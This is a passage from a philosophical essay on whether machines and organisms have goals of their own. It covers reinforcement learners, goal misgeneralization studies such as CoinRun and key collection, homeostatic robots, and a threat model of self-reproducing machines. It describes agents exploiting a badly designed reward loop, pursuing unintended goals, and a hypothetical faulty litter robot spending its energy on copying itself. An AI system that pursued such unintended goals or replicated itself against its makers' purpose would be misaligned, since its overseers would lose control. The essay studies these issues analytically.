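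The designer could instead have given the program +10 for entering the hot square, rather than −10. The same updates would then train it to step in and out of the beam forever, because each return would earn another 10 and reaching the shade would end the run. No fact about the program makes this policy worse for it than avoiding the heat.

Animals also learn from rewards that are only stand-ins for survival. A rat will press a lever for saccharin, which is sweet but gives it no energy. However, sweetness rewards rats because sweet food helped their ancestors survive, whereas the program's reward is there because a person wrote it in.

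### Butlin's case for agents that learn

Computer scientists routinely call such programs agents. Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature assumes artificial systems can act without asking how that is possible. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that they can, and his argument does not depend on survival.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, learning connects a state of its visual system to pecking because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske thinks this is enough to make the pecking an action. Butlin replies that this would make AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, an agent. Training connects some of AlexNet's internal patterns to the label "panda" because they correlate with pictures of pandas, but AlexNet does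 not seem to be pursuing anything.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning: it received the correct answer after each picture, and its own answer had no effect on which picture came next. The grid program never receives the correct move, and each move determines which square it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which squares are worth reaching. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what they contribute to later rewards. The 0.46 in the table is a small example of this sensitivity.

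Butlin connects this to goals through biological functions. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is what earlier hearts were selected for. Like selection, learning preserves features because of their effects. Having a function doesn't make something an agent, since a part such as the heart can have one. But when learning responds to results over a whole sequence of moves, we can explain the moves by what they contribute to reward, and only the whole system makes such sequences. He concludes that the whole system has a goal.

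The wired cart does not qualify, because it never learned anything. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the grid program move for move does not qualify either. The copy would behave identically in every square, but its training only matched moves to squares, without regard to where the moves led. Butlin accepts this result because he thinks agency depends on history. He also says that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first.

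An earthworm inherits its withdrawal from heat, so on a strict reading of Butlin's learning requirement the withdrawal is not an action, though the turn that Yerkes taught his worm might be. The trained program would then have the goal of avoiding heat, but the worm would not. Dennett had asked Dretske why learning should count when evolution and design do not, and Butlin grants that there is more to say in reply. He also says that his proposal still has to be tested on animals. The obvious fix is to count natural selection as well, since it also favours wiring for the results of a whole series of movements. But then learning would no longer be what makes something an agent, and there would have to be some other reason for denying that the cart is one.

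Other critics would require more than Butlin does. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the essential property of an agent its ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. The grid program has no such model. It has learned that going down from A is worth 7.29, but its table doesn't record that going down leads to D. Other reinforcement learners do store which state each action leads to, and they choose by searching ahead. A version of Dickinson's test with the rat and the lever shows the difference. If the shade becomes worthless, a program that searches ahead can change its route as soon as it has that information, while the grid program keeps going there until enough runs with low reward have reduced its estimates. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, credits reinforcement learners in general with minimal agency, and those that search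 ahead with something that may reasonably be called action for reasons.

Rewards may also fail to capture some kinds of goal-pursuit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among the field's dogmas the hypothesis that we can think of every goal as maximising a reward signal. If the hypothesis is false, Butlin's argument can still succeed for the grid program, but reinforcement learning would not be a general way to give systems goals.

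Butlin is right that the program differs from the cart. The program's moves succeed or fail by the standard that shaped them in training, while the cart's turning succeeds or fails only by what its builder wanted. But "a goal of its own" often suggests that the agent also benefits from reaching the goal, and Butlin's argument does not show that the program does.

### If approaching the lamp cooled

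A different test depends on what the system would do if the world worked differently, regardless of the system's history. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would set a different price if it learned that its customers had changed.

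The main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left is the better policy, because the mouse will usually slide right. A mouse that knows about the change and switches to left is responding to the effects of its choice.

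Kenton and colleagues can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the floor is, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Their procedure uses the results of such experiments to identify, under certain assumptions, which variables are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions.

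The test can be applied to the heat-lamp cases by adding a controller that dims the lamp as an object approaches and brightens it as the object retreats. The effect is strong enough that an object cools as it moves toward the lamp. The ice cube stays where it is and has no policy to change. The cart still turns away because its reading is still higher on the side nearer the lamp. As it retreats, the lamp brightens, the readings rise, and the cart drives off faster. Crossing the cart's wires would keep it cool, but the cart cannot do this itself.

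In the grid, the new controller makes B cool and D, E and F hot. Engineers often freeze a program after training, so that its estimates no longer change. A frozen program keeps taking the detour, which now passes through three hot squares. If the program is still learning, the first run through those squares lowers its estimate for going down at A from 7.29 to 2.29, and after a few more such runs it goes right instead.

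The worm's case is more complicated. If the worm steers by comparing its warmth from one moment to the next, it may head for the lamp straight away, because it gets cooler in that direction. This would not be adaptation in the relevant sense, since the worm would be following the same rule with different readings. To test the rule itself, the experimenter has to make it fail, perhaps by delaying the controller so that each step toward the lamp briefly warms the worm before cooling it. A worm that learned to tolerate the brief warmth would pass the test. Heck's worms relearned their turn in the maze, so worms can adapt in some tasks, but that does not show that they can change how they respond to heat.

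The verdicts change again if we count the process that produced each thing as part of the system:

| | By itself | With the process that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cube | No | No |
| Wired cart | No | Yes, if the builder knew about the change |
| Trained program, frozen | No | Yes |
| Trained program, still learning | Yes | Yes |
| Earthworm's escape from heat | Unknown | Yes, over many generations |

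Kenton and colleagues accept this dependence. In their example, a thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. They consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues add that adaptation can be fast, as when a person notices the cold and puts on a coat, or slow, as when a species evolves warmer fur over many generations.

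However, the second column groups together quite different things. With the cart, the builder does all the adapting, so the test has identified the builder as the agent. With the worm, the lineage adapts, while individual worms that crawl the wrong way die. In training, the program's own estimates change, and would do so even if nobody had noticed the lamp behaving oddly. The case for an agent distinct from any person is therefore stronger for the training process than for the cart and its builder.

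Butlin, by contrast, thinks the frozen program is still an agent, because its moves still result from learning that was sensitive to where they led. Both sides agree about what the program will do. We have to mention its earlier runs to explain why it goes down from A, and this supports Butlin. But we also need to know that it can no longer revise what it learned from those runs if we want to predict what it will do under the new lamp. We could define "agent" to suit either explanation or prediction, but a person who has to rely on the program in a changed room should care more about prediction.

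### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

Neither test gives a number for how goal-directed a system is, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does. Its measure is based on Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

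Suppose that a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese allows for mistakes, so it also gives the correct side a probability of 0.8. We score a prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

prediction from the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

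random guess: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* with respect to cheese. It is called "maximum entropy" because the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and how well the mouse does at it. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

The measure was tested on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the program has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The score fell toward zero as more of the program's moves were made random. It also fell when the target area was enlarged, even though the program still played perfectly. Reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal, because many policies would reach it by accident.

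The score is the same whether a system pursues a goal or avoids it. A mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69, because reversing the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. The measure would likewise give the cart that avoids heat and the cart that drives towards it the same score with respect to heat. The score also doesn't depend on where the behaviour came from, so a wired cart and a trained program that make the same moves score the same.

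The score also depends on which variables we choose. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. Even the ice cube can score 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. It does so if the lamp is on half the time and we treat melting or staying frozen as the ice's "choice" and being a puddle exactly when the lamp is on as its goal. Someone therefore has to decide what could sensibly count as a choice and a goal before using the measure, and that decision was much of the original problem.

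Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a grid with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. Every policy is equally good at reaching the black hole, so whether the mouse counts as seeking it depends on how we set up the model. They also ask whether a mouse that goes to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. The black hole is not much of a problem, because a score of zero can mean that the situation gives no evidence. The question about the cheese is more serious, and we met a similar one when asking whether the worm escapes warmth or dryness. There may be no final answer about exactly what the mouse wants, but experiments can still rule out many candidates. If we swap the cheese for olives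 and the mouse loses interest, it was not just after food.

Such experiments matter because two goals can predict the same behaviour in every situation the system has faced so far. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a true goal from one that only coincided with it in the situations they observed.

### When the program learns a different goal

The grid program already has this ambiguity. If we freeze it after training and move the lamp from B to E, it still goes down from A and through D, E and F, into the beam. We called it a program trained to avoid heat, and that was true of the training, but it learned a route. It detects only which square it is in, so heat has no effect on it once its estimates stop changing.

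Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied more capable programs in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one experiment, the program controlled a character in the video game CoinRun, who jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The program earned a reward only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program usually ran past it to the end. It still cleared the obstacles skilfully, so it was not simply confused. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

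In another of their games, the program was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key worked well. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the program kept collecting keys it didn't need, because it had learned to pursue the keys themselves, which had been only a means of opening chests.

Rohin Shah and colleagues reported further cases later that year in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*. One program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed it, although it was losing reward at every step and its input included this loss.

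Ulisse Mini and colleagues later looked inside such a program in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the network by altering them. But the corner also attracted the network, and whether it went to the corner or the cheese depended on the maze, so it had at least two goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent programs from learning the wrong goal. They trained programs on levels chosen because the program fell far short of the best possible score there. These programs learned the wrong goal less often than programs trained on random levels, though the method did not always work.

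These results rule out one simple version of the claim that a machine's goals are its designer's. In CoinRun, the designer wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it for exactly that, yet the program ran to the end of the level. Nobody had that goal beforehand, so it cannot have passed from a person to the program. The earlier builder who forgot to cross the cart's wires also got a machine that did something he did not want, but he could have found his mistake by looking at the wiring, while the CoinRun reward contained no such mistake.

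A defender of derived goals can say that running right was only a malfunction and that the program's real goal was still the coin. Butlin's account gives this some support, because the program's moves persisted because they led to coins. By that standard, the program fails when it runs past the coin. But predictions of its next move based on that goal would be wrong most of the time. Natural selection produces the same split between what a behavior is for and what guides it. If the worm avoids warmth as a sign of drying out, its crawl is still for staying moist even in humid air, though it steers away from warmth.

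The CoinRun program was likewise trained to collect coins, but it steers to the right. What it steers towards depends as much on the levels it trained on and how its network generalises as on what the designer intended. It doesn't follow that the program has anything to gain. Running to the end of the level without the coin is of no use to the designer or the program.

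## Robots that must act to keep running

The CoinRun program exists for just as long whether it reaches the coin, runs past it or falls into a pit. Ayn Rand thought that nothing in that position could have goals. Her example, in the essay "The Objectivist Ethics", was "an immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but that nothing can affect, damage or destroy. Rand concluded that the robot would have nothing to lose, so nothing could be for or against it, and it could have no interests or goals. Moen (2012) quotes the passage and examines it closely in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*.

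### From existence to needs to values

Rand defined a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep. Her argument about the robot has four steps:

1. Only something that can cease to exist through its own failure to act has needs.
2. Only something with needs can have values.
3. The robot goes on existing whatever it does or fails to do.
4. So the robot has no needs, and therefore no values.

In the *Life* entry of the Ayn Rand Lexicon, Rand says that inanimate matter exists unconditionally, whereas an organism exists only while it keeps up a specific course of action. An earthworm dies if it stops breathing, and it needs moisture to breathe, so damp soil is good for it. The robot would lose nothing by standing still for a century, so a charging point is no better for it than a furnace.

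If the argument works, it shows that nothing is good or bad for the robot, but not that the robot has no goals in any sense. The cart with two heat sensors steers away from the lamp because of its wiring, and an indestructible cart with the same wiring would steer the same way. The argument also gives only a necessary condition for having values. Building a robot that can perish removes Rand's reason for denying that it has values, but does not by itself give a reason to think that it does.

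Hans Jonas reached a related view in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) by thinking about metabolism. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it survives only by continuing to exchange matter with its surroundings. Its existence is therefore always at stake for it. Jonas thought cybernetics had missed this, because an organism must keep going to exist at all, whereas a feedback machine still exists when it is switched off. He also denied that burning fuel is the same as metabolism, since fuel passes through an engine without becoming part of it, while food becomes part of the body that digests it.

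Jonas's standard for machines is stricter than the one in Rand's argument, since a robot that found its own fuel would still be an engine in his sense. He also held that even the simplest organism is concerned with its own continuation, while Rand denied that the automatic functions of living things have any purpose. Jonas's claim about organisms is doubtful, because the fact that a bacterium dies when its metabolism stops doesn't show that it cares whether it dies.

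### Houses, computers and storm clouds

Michael Huemer attacks the contrast between living and non-living things in his *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*. If "unconditional" existence means nothing can destroy a thing, a house that burns down is a counterexample. Rand says matter changes form but cannot cease to exist. That is equally true of the matter in an organism.

Her defenders can reply that the house, like the ice cube, could have done nothing to save itself. So Huemer gives examples of lifeless things whose survival depends on what they do. If his computer keeps malfunctioning, he may destroy it. A storm cloud that moves over a plain and rains may use itself up, and it will dissipate unless it absorbs more water vapour.

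The computer is the easier case to answer. Working well preserves it only because its owner wants a working computer. A farmer might likewise get rid of a sheepdog that bites sheep, but the dog's breathing and digestion also keep it alive, and would do so even if the farmer forgot about it. Nothing the computer does repairs or fuels it. Rand's first step should therefore refer to activity that directly maintains the thing acting, not activity that leads someone else to maintain it.

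This revision does not exclude the cloud, which does last by taking in vapour. Huemer expects someone to call the cloud passive, and answers that sponges and mussels do not do much either. But he underrates mussels, which can each pump more than a litre of water an hour through their gills, using energy from their food, and which close their shells when the tide goes out. A cloud gets vapour only if rising air happens to bring it. The cloud also makes very little of the structure that keeps it going, although, as with the candle flame, that is a difference of degree.

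Huemer similarly argues that a living thing can exist for a short while without acting and a computer for longer, but neither lasts forever. Some living things outlast computers. In 2005, researchers in Israel germinated a date seed that had neither fed nor grown for about 2,000 years. If conditionality means that a thing perishes soon after it stops acting, the seed's existence was not conditional.

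Huemer concludes that Rand's ethics has lost its foundation, because it needed a difference in kind between things that can have values and things that cannot. An account of goals is less vulnerable to this objection, since it can allow that a mussel depends on its own activity much more than a cloud does and that some machines might fall in between.

### Feeling without danger

Rand's robot seems to have no values partly because she made it so strange. Huemer points out that a thing that nothing can affect could not perceive, and a thing that cannot change in any respect could not move. But her argument requires only that the robot be indestructible, so he imagines an immortal robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and wants to learn philosophy. It would be odd to insist that nothing could be good or bad for this robot. Huemer adds that Rand would need an argument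 to claim that an immortal thing could not have such feelings.

Moen uses two robots to consider the danger of destruction and the capacity to feel separately. The first can perish and can act to prevent it, but feels nothing. He thinks it would only be "moving stuff around" and would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The second can never cease to exist but has the full range of human emotions, and would be very sad if its house burned down. Moen thinks it clearly has a reason not to burn the house down. If he is right about both, being destructible is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values.

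A defender of Rand can say that feelings exist to guide living things toward what keeps them alive, so a thing that could not die would have no feelings. Moen accepts that sentience evolved to promote life and reproduction, but replies that something can exist without serving a purpose. He also describes a patient who can pay five dollars for an anaesthetic before an operation. If she does not, the nurses will strap her down and the surgeon will wear earplugs, so the only difference will be the pain. She has a good reason to pay, even though the anaesthetic will not affect her survival.

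The best reply on Rand's behalf is that the patient is alive, and that she can feel pain only because pain protected her ancestors. On this view, her case shows that a living thing can value more than survival, but not that something which had never faced death could value anything. This may be right about where pain comes from, but it doesn't answer the objection raised by the immortal robot. If the robot suffers, its suffering is bad for it, however it came to be able to suffer. Earlier in the essay, though, Moen agrees with Rand that values exist only in relation to living agents. He has to give up that claim unless his immortal robot counts as alive.

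Moen's robot without feelings is less convincing as a general argument, because the same reasoning would apply to a tree. Moen is asking what gives an agent reasons to act, and a tree presumably has none. But a tree still needs water, in the sense that it will die without it and uses its own roots and leaves to get and use it. Binswanger's theory uses this weaker sense of need. It is also the only kind of need we could find evidence of in present machines, because we can check whether a robot depends on its own actions to keep running, but we have no agreed way to check whether it feels anything.

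### Robots that eat

Engineers in Bristol spent years trying to build robots that get their energy from food. Their first attempt, SlugBot, failed, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*. They then tried microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through a wire to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen, and the current can charge a capacitor that runs a motor.

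EcoBot-I ran on glucose and could move toward light without a conventional power supply, as an early paper called *Energetically autonomous robots* reports. Its successor, EcoBot-II, could use less refined food. In another paper of the same name, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) tested sugar, fruit and dead flies in the fuel cells and found that EcoBot-II could run for 12 days, although people had to put the flies in.

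EcoBot-III, a very slow robot from 2010, had an artificial gut and 48 fuel cells in two tiers. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues designed it to collect food and water, digest the food and get rid of the waste. It emptied its gut every 24 hours, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010), and used only about one per cent of the chemical energy in its food. At that rate, the robot would get 0.17 joules from a milligram of carbohydrate, enough to lift 17 grams by one metre, while an animal would get about 17 joules.

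Popular Science says that EcoBot-III survived "unaided" for up to seven days. This overstates its independence, since the researchers provided the sludge it used as fuel. A mechanical failure ended the seven-day run, and the robot could not repair itself.

EcoBot-III needs food to run, but not to exist. If it runs out, its motors stop, but its frame and wires stay intact, and someone can refill it and start it again. Putting food in the gut of a worm that has starved to death does not revive it. The robot's food also never becomes part of its frame or motors, so Jonas would have classed it with engines. The bacteria that feed and reproduce inside the fuel cells are the only parts of EcoBot-III that clearly have needs. A cow also depends on bacteria in its gut, but its own cells die too if it does not eat.

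### A body made of spare parts

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) studied how a robot could grow and repair its body, a problem not addressed in the EcoBot-III work. They set two conditions for what they call robot metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it can take in only energy and robots or robot parts.

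The robots consist of bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres, and has a magnet at each end that can grip other bars at many angles. A single bar on its own can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

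With the stick, the robot went down a 10-degree slope 66.5 per cent faster, at about 3.0 millimetres a second instead of 1.8. It covered less ground with each step, about 4.8 centimetres compared with 6.6, but each step took 16 seconds instead of 36.

In another experiment, the robot replaced a bar whose battery had failed. It first attached itself to a fresh bar. The dead bar then shortened, let go and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position and lifted the new bar into place. Wyder and colleagues compare the dead bar's release to programmed cell death in animals.

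A person controlled all of this from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. People also charged the batteries, supplied finished bars, and built the slopes, the ledge and the obstacle that the diamond leaned on while it folded. Each bar contained more than $200 worth of materials. The operator made 37 attempts at folding while the team adjusted the surroundings, and succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. When one robot lifted others into shape from above, the team needed 61 trials, and formed three tetrahedrons in the ten attempts after its final change to the set-up.

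Wyder and colleagues also simulated bars that received random commands. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, the diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent, but no tetrahedron formed. They still argue that bars could grow by themselves while acting at random, because an operator managed to fold the bars into a tetrahedron and longer simulations would eventually produce one. That shows only that the chance is not zero. With no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance is probably below about 0.15 per cent per run, which would be too low for a worm to survive if it found food at that rate.

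*Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022) distinguishes systems that continuously synthesise their own parts from machines that copy themselves using supplied materials, and places today's self-replicating robots in the second group. Needing ready-made parts is a less serious limitation than it may seem, because animals use supplied parts too. Humans have to get nine of the twenty standard amino acids from food because our cells cannot make them. However, an animal has more work left to do once its parts arrive. A cell has to link hundreds of amino acids in the right order to make one protein, while a Truss Link arrives with its motors, battery and controller already inside.

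The keyboard is a more serious problem for the claim that the robot looked after itself. The operator, not the robot, detected that the stick had failed and used the robot's motors to replace it. The robot's body can take in new parts, but nothing in the robot causes it to get a part when it lacks one.

### Reward for getting closer to a set point

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complain that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They propose machines that would have self-preservation as an overarching goal and would regulate their own condition, as organisms do when they keep their temperature, water and chemistry within the limits that life requires. This regulation is called homeostasis. They suggest building such machines from soft materials, some of which can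 sense damage or heal, but they did not build one.

They think the machines might acquire something equivalent to feelings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* makes the stronger claim that a robot able to sense danger to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour. But a phone can detect that it is overheating and shut itself down, and this gives us no reason to think it feels hot.

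Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns the idea into a rule for training. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out the best-known version in 2014. Each internal quantity has a set point, and the program earns reward by bringing the whole set of quantities closer to their set points. In a simple form with two quantities:

distance = √(energy error² + temperature error²)

reward = distance before the action − distance after it

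Suppose a robot under a heat lamp is 30 units short of energy and 40 units too hot. Its distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50. Leaving the lamp removes the excess heat but uses 2 units of energy, so the robot is 32 units short. Its distance falls to √(32² + 0²) = 32, and the reward for leaving is 50 − 32 = 18.

If the robot goes back under the lamp, it uses another 2 units and becomes 40 too hot again. The distance rises to √(34² + 40²), or about 52.5, and the reward is −20.5. The total reward for the round trip is −2.5. This scheme is better than the grid program's, which gave a reward of 10 for every entry into the hot square and would have made the program step in and out forever. Here the rewards for any series of actions add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so the robot can't accumulate reward by repeating a loop.

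The value of an action also depends on the robot's condition, just as the value of a meal depends on the animal's. Ten units of charge are worth 10 once the robot has left the lamp. Under the lamp, with the battery 30 units short, the same charge reduces the distance only from 50 to about 44.7, so it is worth about 5.3. If the battery is already at its set point, ten more units move it away and the reward is −10.

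### Whether a represented need is a need

The word "need" in a description of this program could refer to either the number the program is designed to reduce or the condition the robot's body must be in to keep working. We can test whether these are the same by changing one without the other.

Suppose an engineer raises the temperature set point by 40 units and changes nothing else. The robot under the lamp now has no temperature error, and its distance is 30. If it leaves, it will be 40 units too cold and 32 units short of energy, so the distance will be about 51.2 and the reward about −21.2. The program will learn to stay under the lamp while its solder melts, because changing the set point changes the reward but not the effect of heat on the circuits. A simulated robot may have no circuits to protect, and "energy" could be the name of any number that falls by 2 at each step.

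*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) makes a similar criticism of earlier systems. Those systems had to keep certain arbitrary values within a range, which their designers called "homeostatic", but failing to do so had no effect on the system's own operation. Man, Damasio and Neven therefore built a network that could damage its own ability to learn.

The network's task was to recognise handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which is how far it adjusts itself after each example, started at 0.005. At regular intervals, the network could "ingest" the current digit, which changed this rate, or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the rate by a tenth of its starting value, and one from 5 to 9 raised it by the same amount. To decide, the network simulated itself with and without the change on recent examples and chose the more accurate version. The experimenters kept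 swapping labels, so that pictures of zeros, for example, might count as nines and vice versa.

When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. When labels were swapped 500 times in each pass through the training data, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. Man and colleagues think this shows the benefit of making a learner vulnerable, because a network that misidentifies a digit will wrongly predict the effect of ingesting it.

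Their printed algorithm, however, changes the learning rate according to the digit the network identifies, so a network that mistakes a 9 for a 0 gets the effect of a 0. The mistake changes which option is available, but the effect always matches the digit the network identified. The comparison networks had learning rates that were either constant or drifted randomly, and Man and colleagues say that they did not test against standard methods for adjusting the rate, such as ADAM. The advantage may therefore come simply from having a learning rate that responds to change.

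The network is still a better candidate for having needs than the robot with an editable set point, because its learning rate affects how well it works. But a network with a terrible learning rate continues to exist and gives wrong answers, which matter because people wanted right ones.

A system can represent a need and also have it. Hunger represents an animal's need for food, and it can be wrong, as when a sick animal that has to eat does not feel hungry. The animal still needs food because its body breaks down without it. A machine would have needs in this thin sense if its own activity kept its body from breaking down, whatever its set points were. We could build such a machine by combining the projects. It would find its own fuel, as EcoBot-III did, and use the energy to replace worn parts, as the tetrahedron did, with a homeostatic program in place of the person at the keyboard. If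 it stopped feeding, it would stop replacing its parts and gradually fall apart. None of these groups built such a robot.

*Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (2025) contrasts organisms, whose goals come from the need to preserve themselves, with machine-learning systems, whose targets come from outside and are unrelated to their material survival. The combined robot would fit neither description, because a person would have chosen its set points but a badly chosen one would destroy it.

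### Machines that multiply

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks machines of roughly this kind would be more dangerous than very intelligent ones. He argues that intelligence alone does not motivate behaviour, and that bacteria were agents long before anything could reason. He contrasts a mechanical agent, which works toward goals set from outside, with a biological agent, which works first to maintain itself. His definition of a biological agent, taken from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, requires a system that helps produce its own components, can reproduce, and captures energy for metabolic work.

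A machine that met this definition could spread like an invasive species. Hossaini's examples include zebra mussels, which do great damage without any plan. He also describes a simple robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and he thinks its limited vision, mobility and memory helped it to do so. He says a robot like this could cause widespread harm if it could also produce its own replacements. That is a very big assumption, since the 1998 robot could not build anything, EcoBot-III did not reproduce, and the Truss Links could assemble new robots only from finished bars.

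Hossaini wants engineering standards that limit a machine's ability to get energy directly from its environment. He also proposes energy audits of computer networks, in case self-maintaining agents have already emerged there, though he gives no evidence that any have. The audits could be useful, since a program that copies itself uses electricity. The limit on gathering energy is less useful, because it would cover a harmless road sign with a solar panel but not a program that spreads through data centres on power that other people have paid for. Gathering energy is only one part of biological agency as he defines it, and reproduction is the part that would let a machine spread.

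Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reply that any agency machines appear to have comes from outside and reflects the agency of the people who made them. This fairly describes the Truss Links, which had an operator at the keyboard. It would be less accurate for machines that reproduced with variations. Suppose a town builds 1,000 solar-powered robots to collect litter and copy themselves. One has a fault that makes it ignore litter and spend all its energy on copying. If each normal robot leaves two working copies per generation and each faulty one leaves four, the faulty robots will outnumber the rest after ten generations. They would gather sunlight because doing so had enabled earlier robots to make more copies, and they would not collect the litter the town built them to collect.

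## Duplicated, engineered and simulated organisms

The robots and programs are made of different materials from the earthworm, somebody designed them, and they have no ancestors that escaped from heat. Three unusual cases separate these differences. An accidental copy of the worm would have its body without its history. A body that engineers build from frog cells has living parts in an arrangement no frog ever had. A simulated worm has, at best, the pattern of a worm's activity without the matter.

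### An earthworm made by lightning

Selected-effect theories explain what a trait is for by what it did in the past. The philosopher Larry Wright prepared the way for them in his paper "Functions" (1973), which proposes that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but on Wright's definition only pumping is its function, since animals have hearts because hearts pump. Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 with the example of a scientist whose gas hose cracks, and who is knocked out by the gas before he can mend it. The crack is still there because it releases gas, and gas escapes because the crack is there, so Wright's definition makes releasing gas the function of the crack.

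Ruth Millikan's book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) avoids this result by requiring copying. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because they had a certain effect. The crack is not a copy of earlier cracks. The theory also allows for malfunction, since a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping if it exists partly because earlier hearts pumped. Some functions come from whatever produced the thing, and *In Defense of Proper Functions* points out that such a thing may come out too misshapen to perform its function.

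Suppose that lightning strikes a compost heap and, by coincidence, creates an exact copy of our earthworm. Under the lamp it contracts, turns and crawls away, because its nerves and muscles are just like the original's. But it has no parents, and no earlier worm's success explains why it has them. On a selected-effect theory, its muscles are not for crawling and its skin is not for breathing, so its crawl has no goal. The same follows from Binswanger's goal-causation, at least for the first crawl.

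In the best-known version of this story, from 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and turns a dead tree into his replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it had any thoughts, because it cannot recognise friends it has never met. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) compares this passage with one she wrote in 1984 about an accidental double of the reader. Davidson was worried that his double had no personal past, whereas Millikan was worried that hers had no evolutionary past. The evolutionary past matters more for an inherited response like withdrawal from heat. The personal past would matter if lightning copied the worm that Yerkes trained, since the copy would turn toward the damp chamber without having had any trials.

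Millikan argues that Swampman's organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Her reason is that no single science could cover both Swampman and humans. Earthworms resemble one another because they inherit copies of the same genes and selection weeds out most harmful changes, so a student who dissects one learns about the rest. Swampman resembles people in general only because he resembles Davidson, who happens to be a person, and nothing about humanity caused that resemblance.

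She is right that the copy would not be an earthworm in the biologist's sense. But the soup example does not show that the copy's organs have no functions. Breathing through its skin keeps the copy alive regardless of an observer's interests, while being good to eat does not. The copy's parts maintain one another from the first instant, so by the standard of closure it has the same goals as the original.

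### What the missing history would explain

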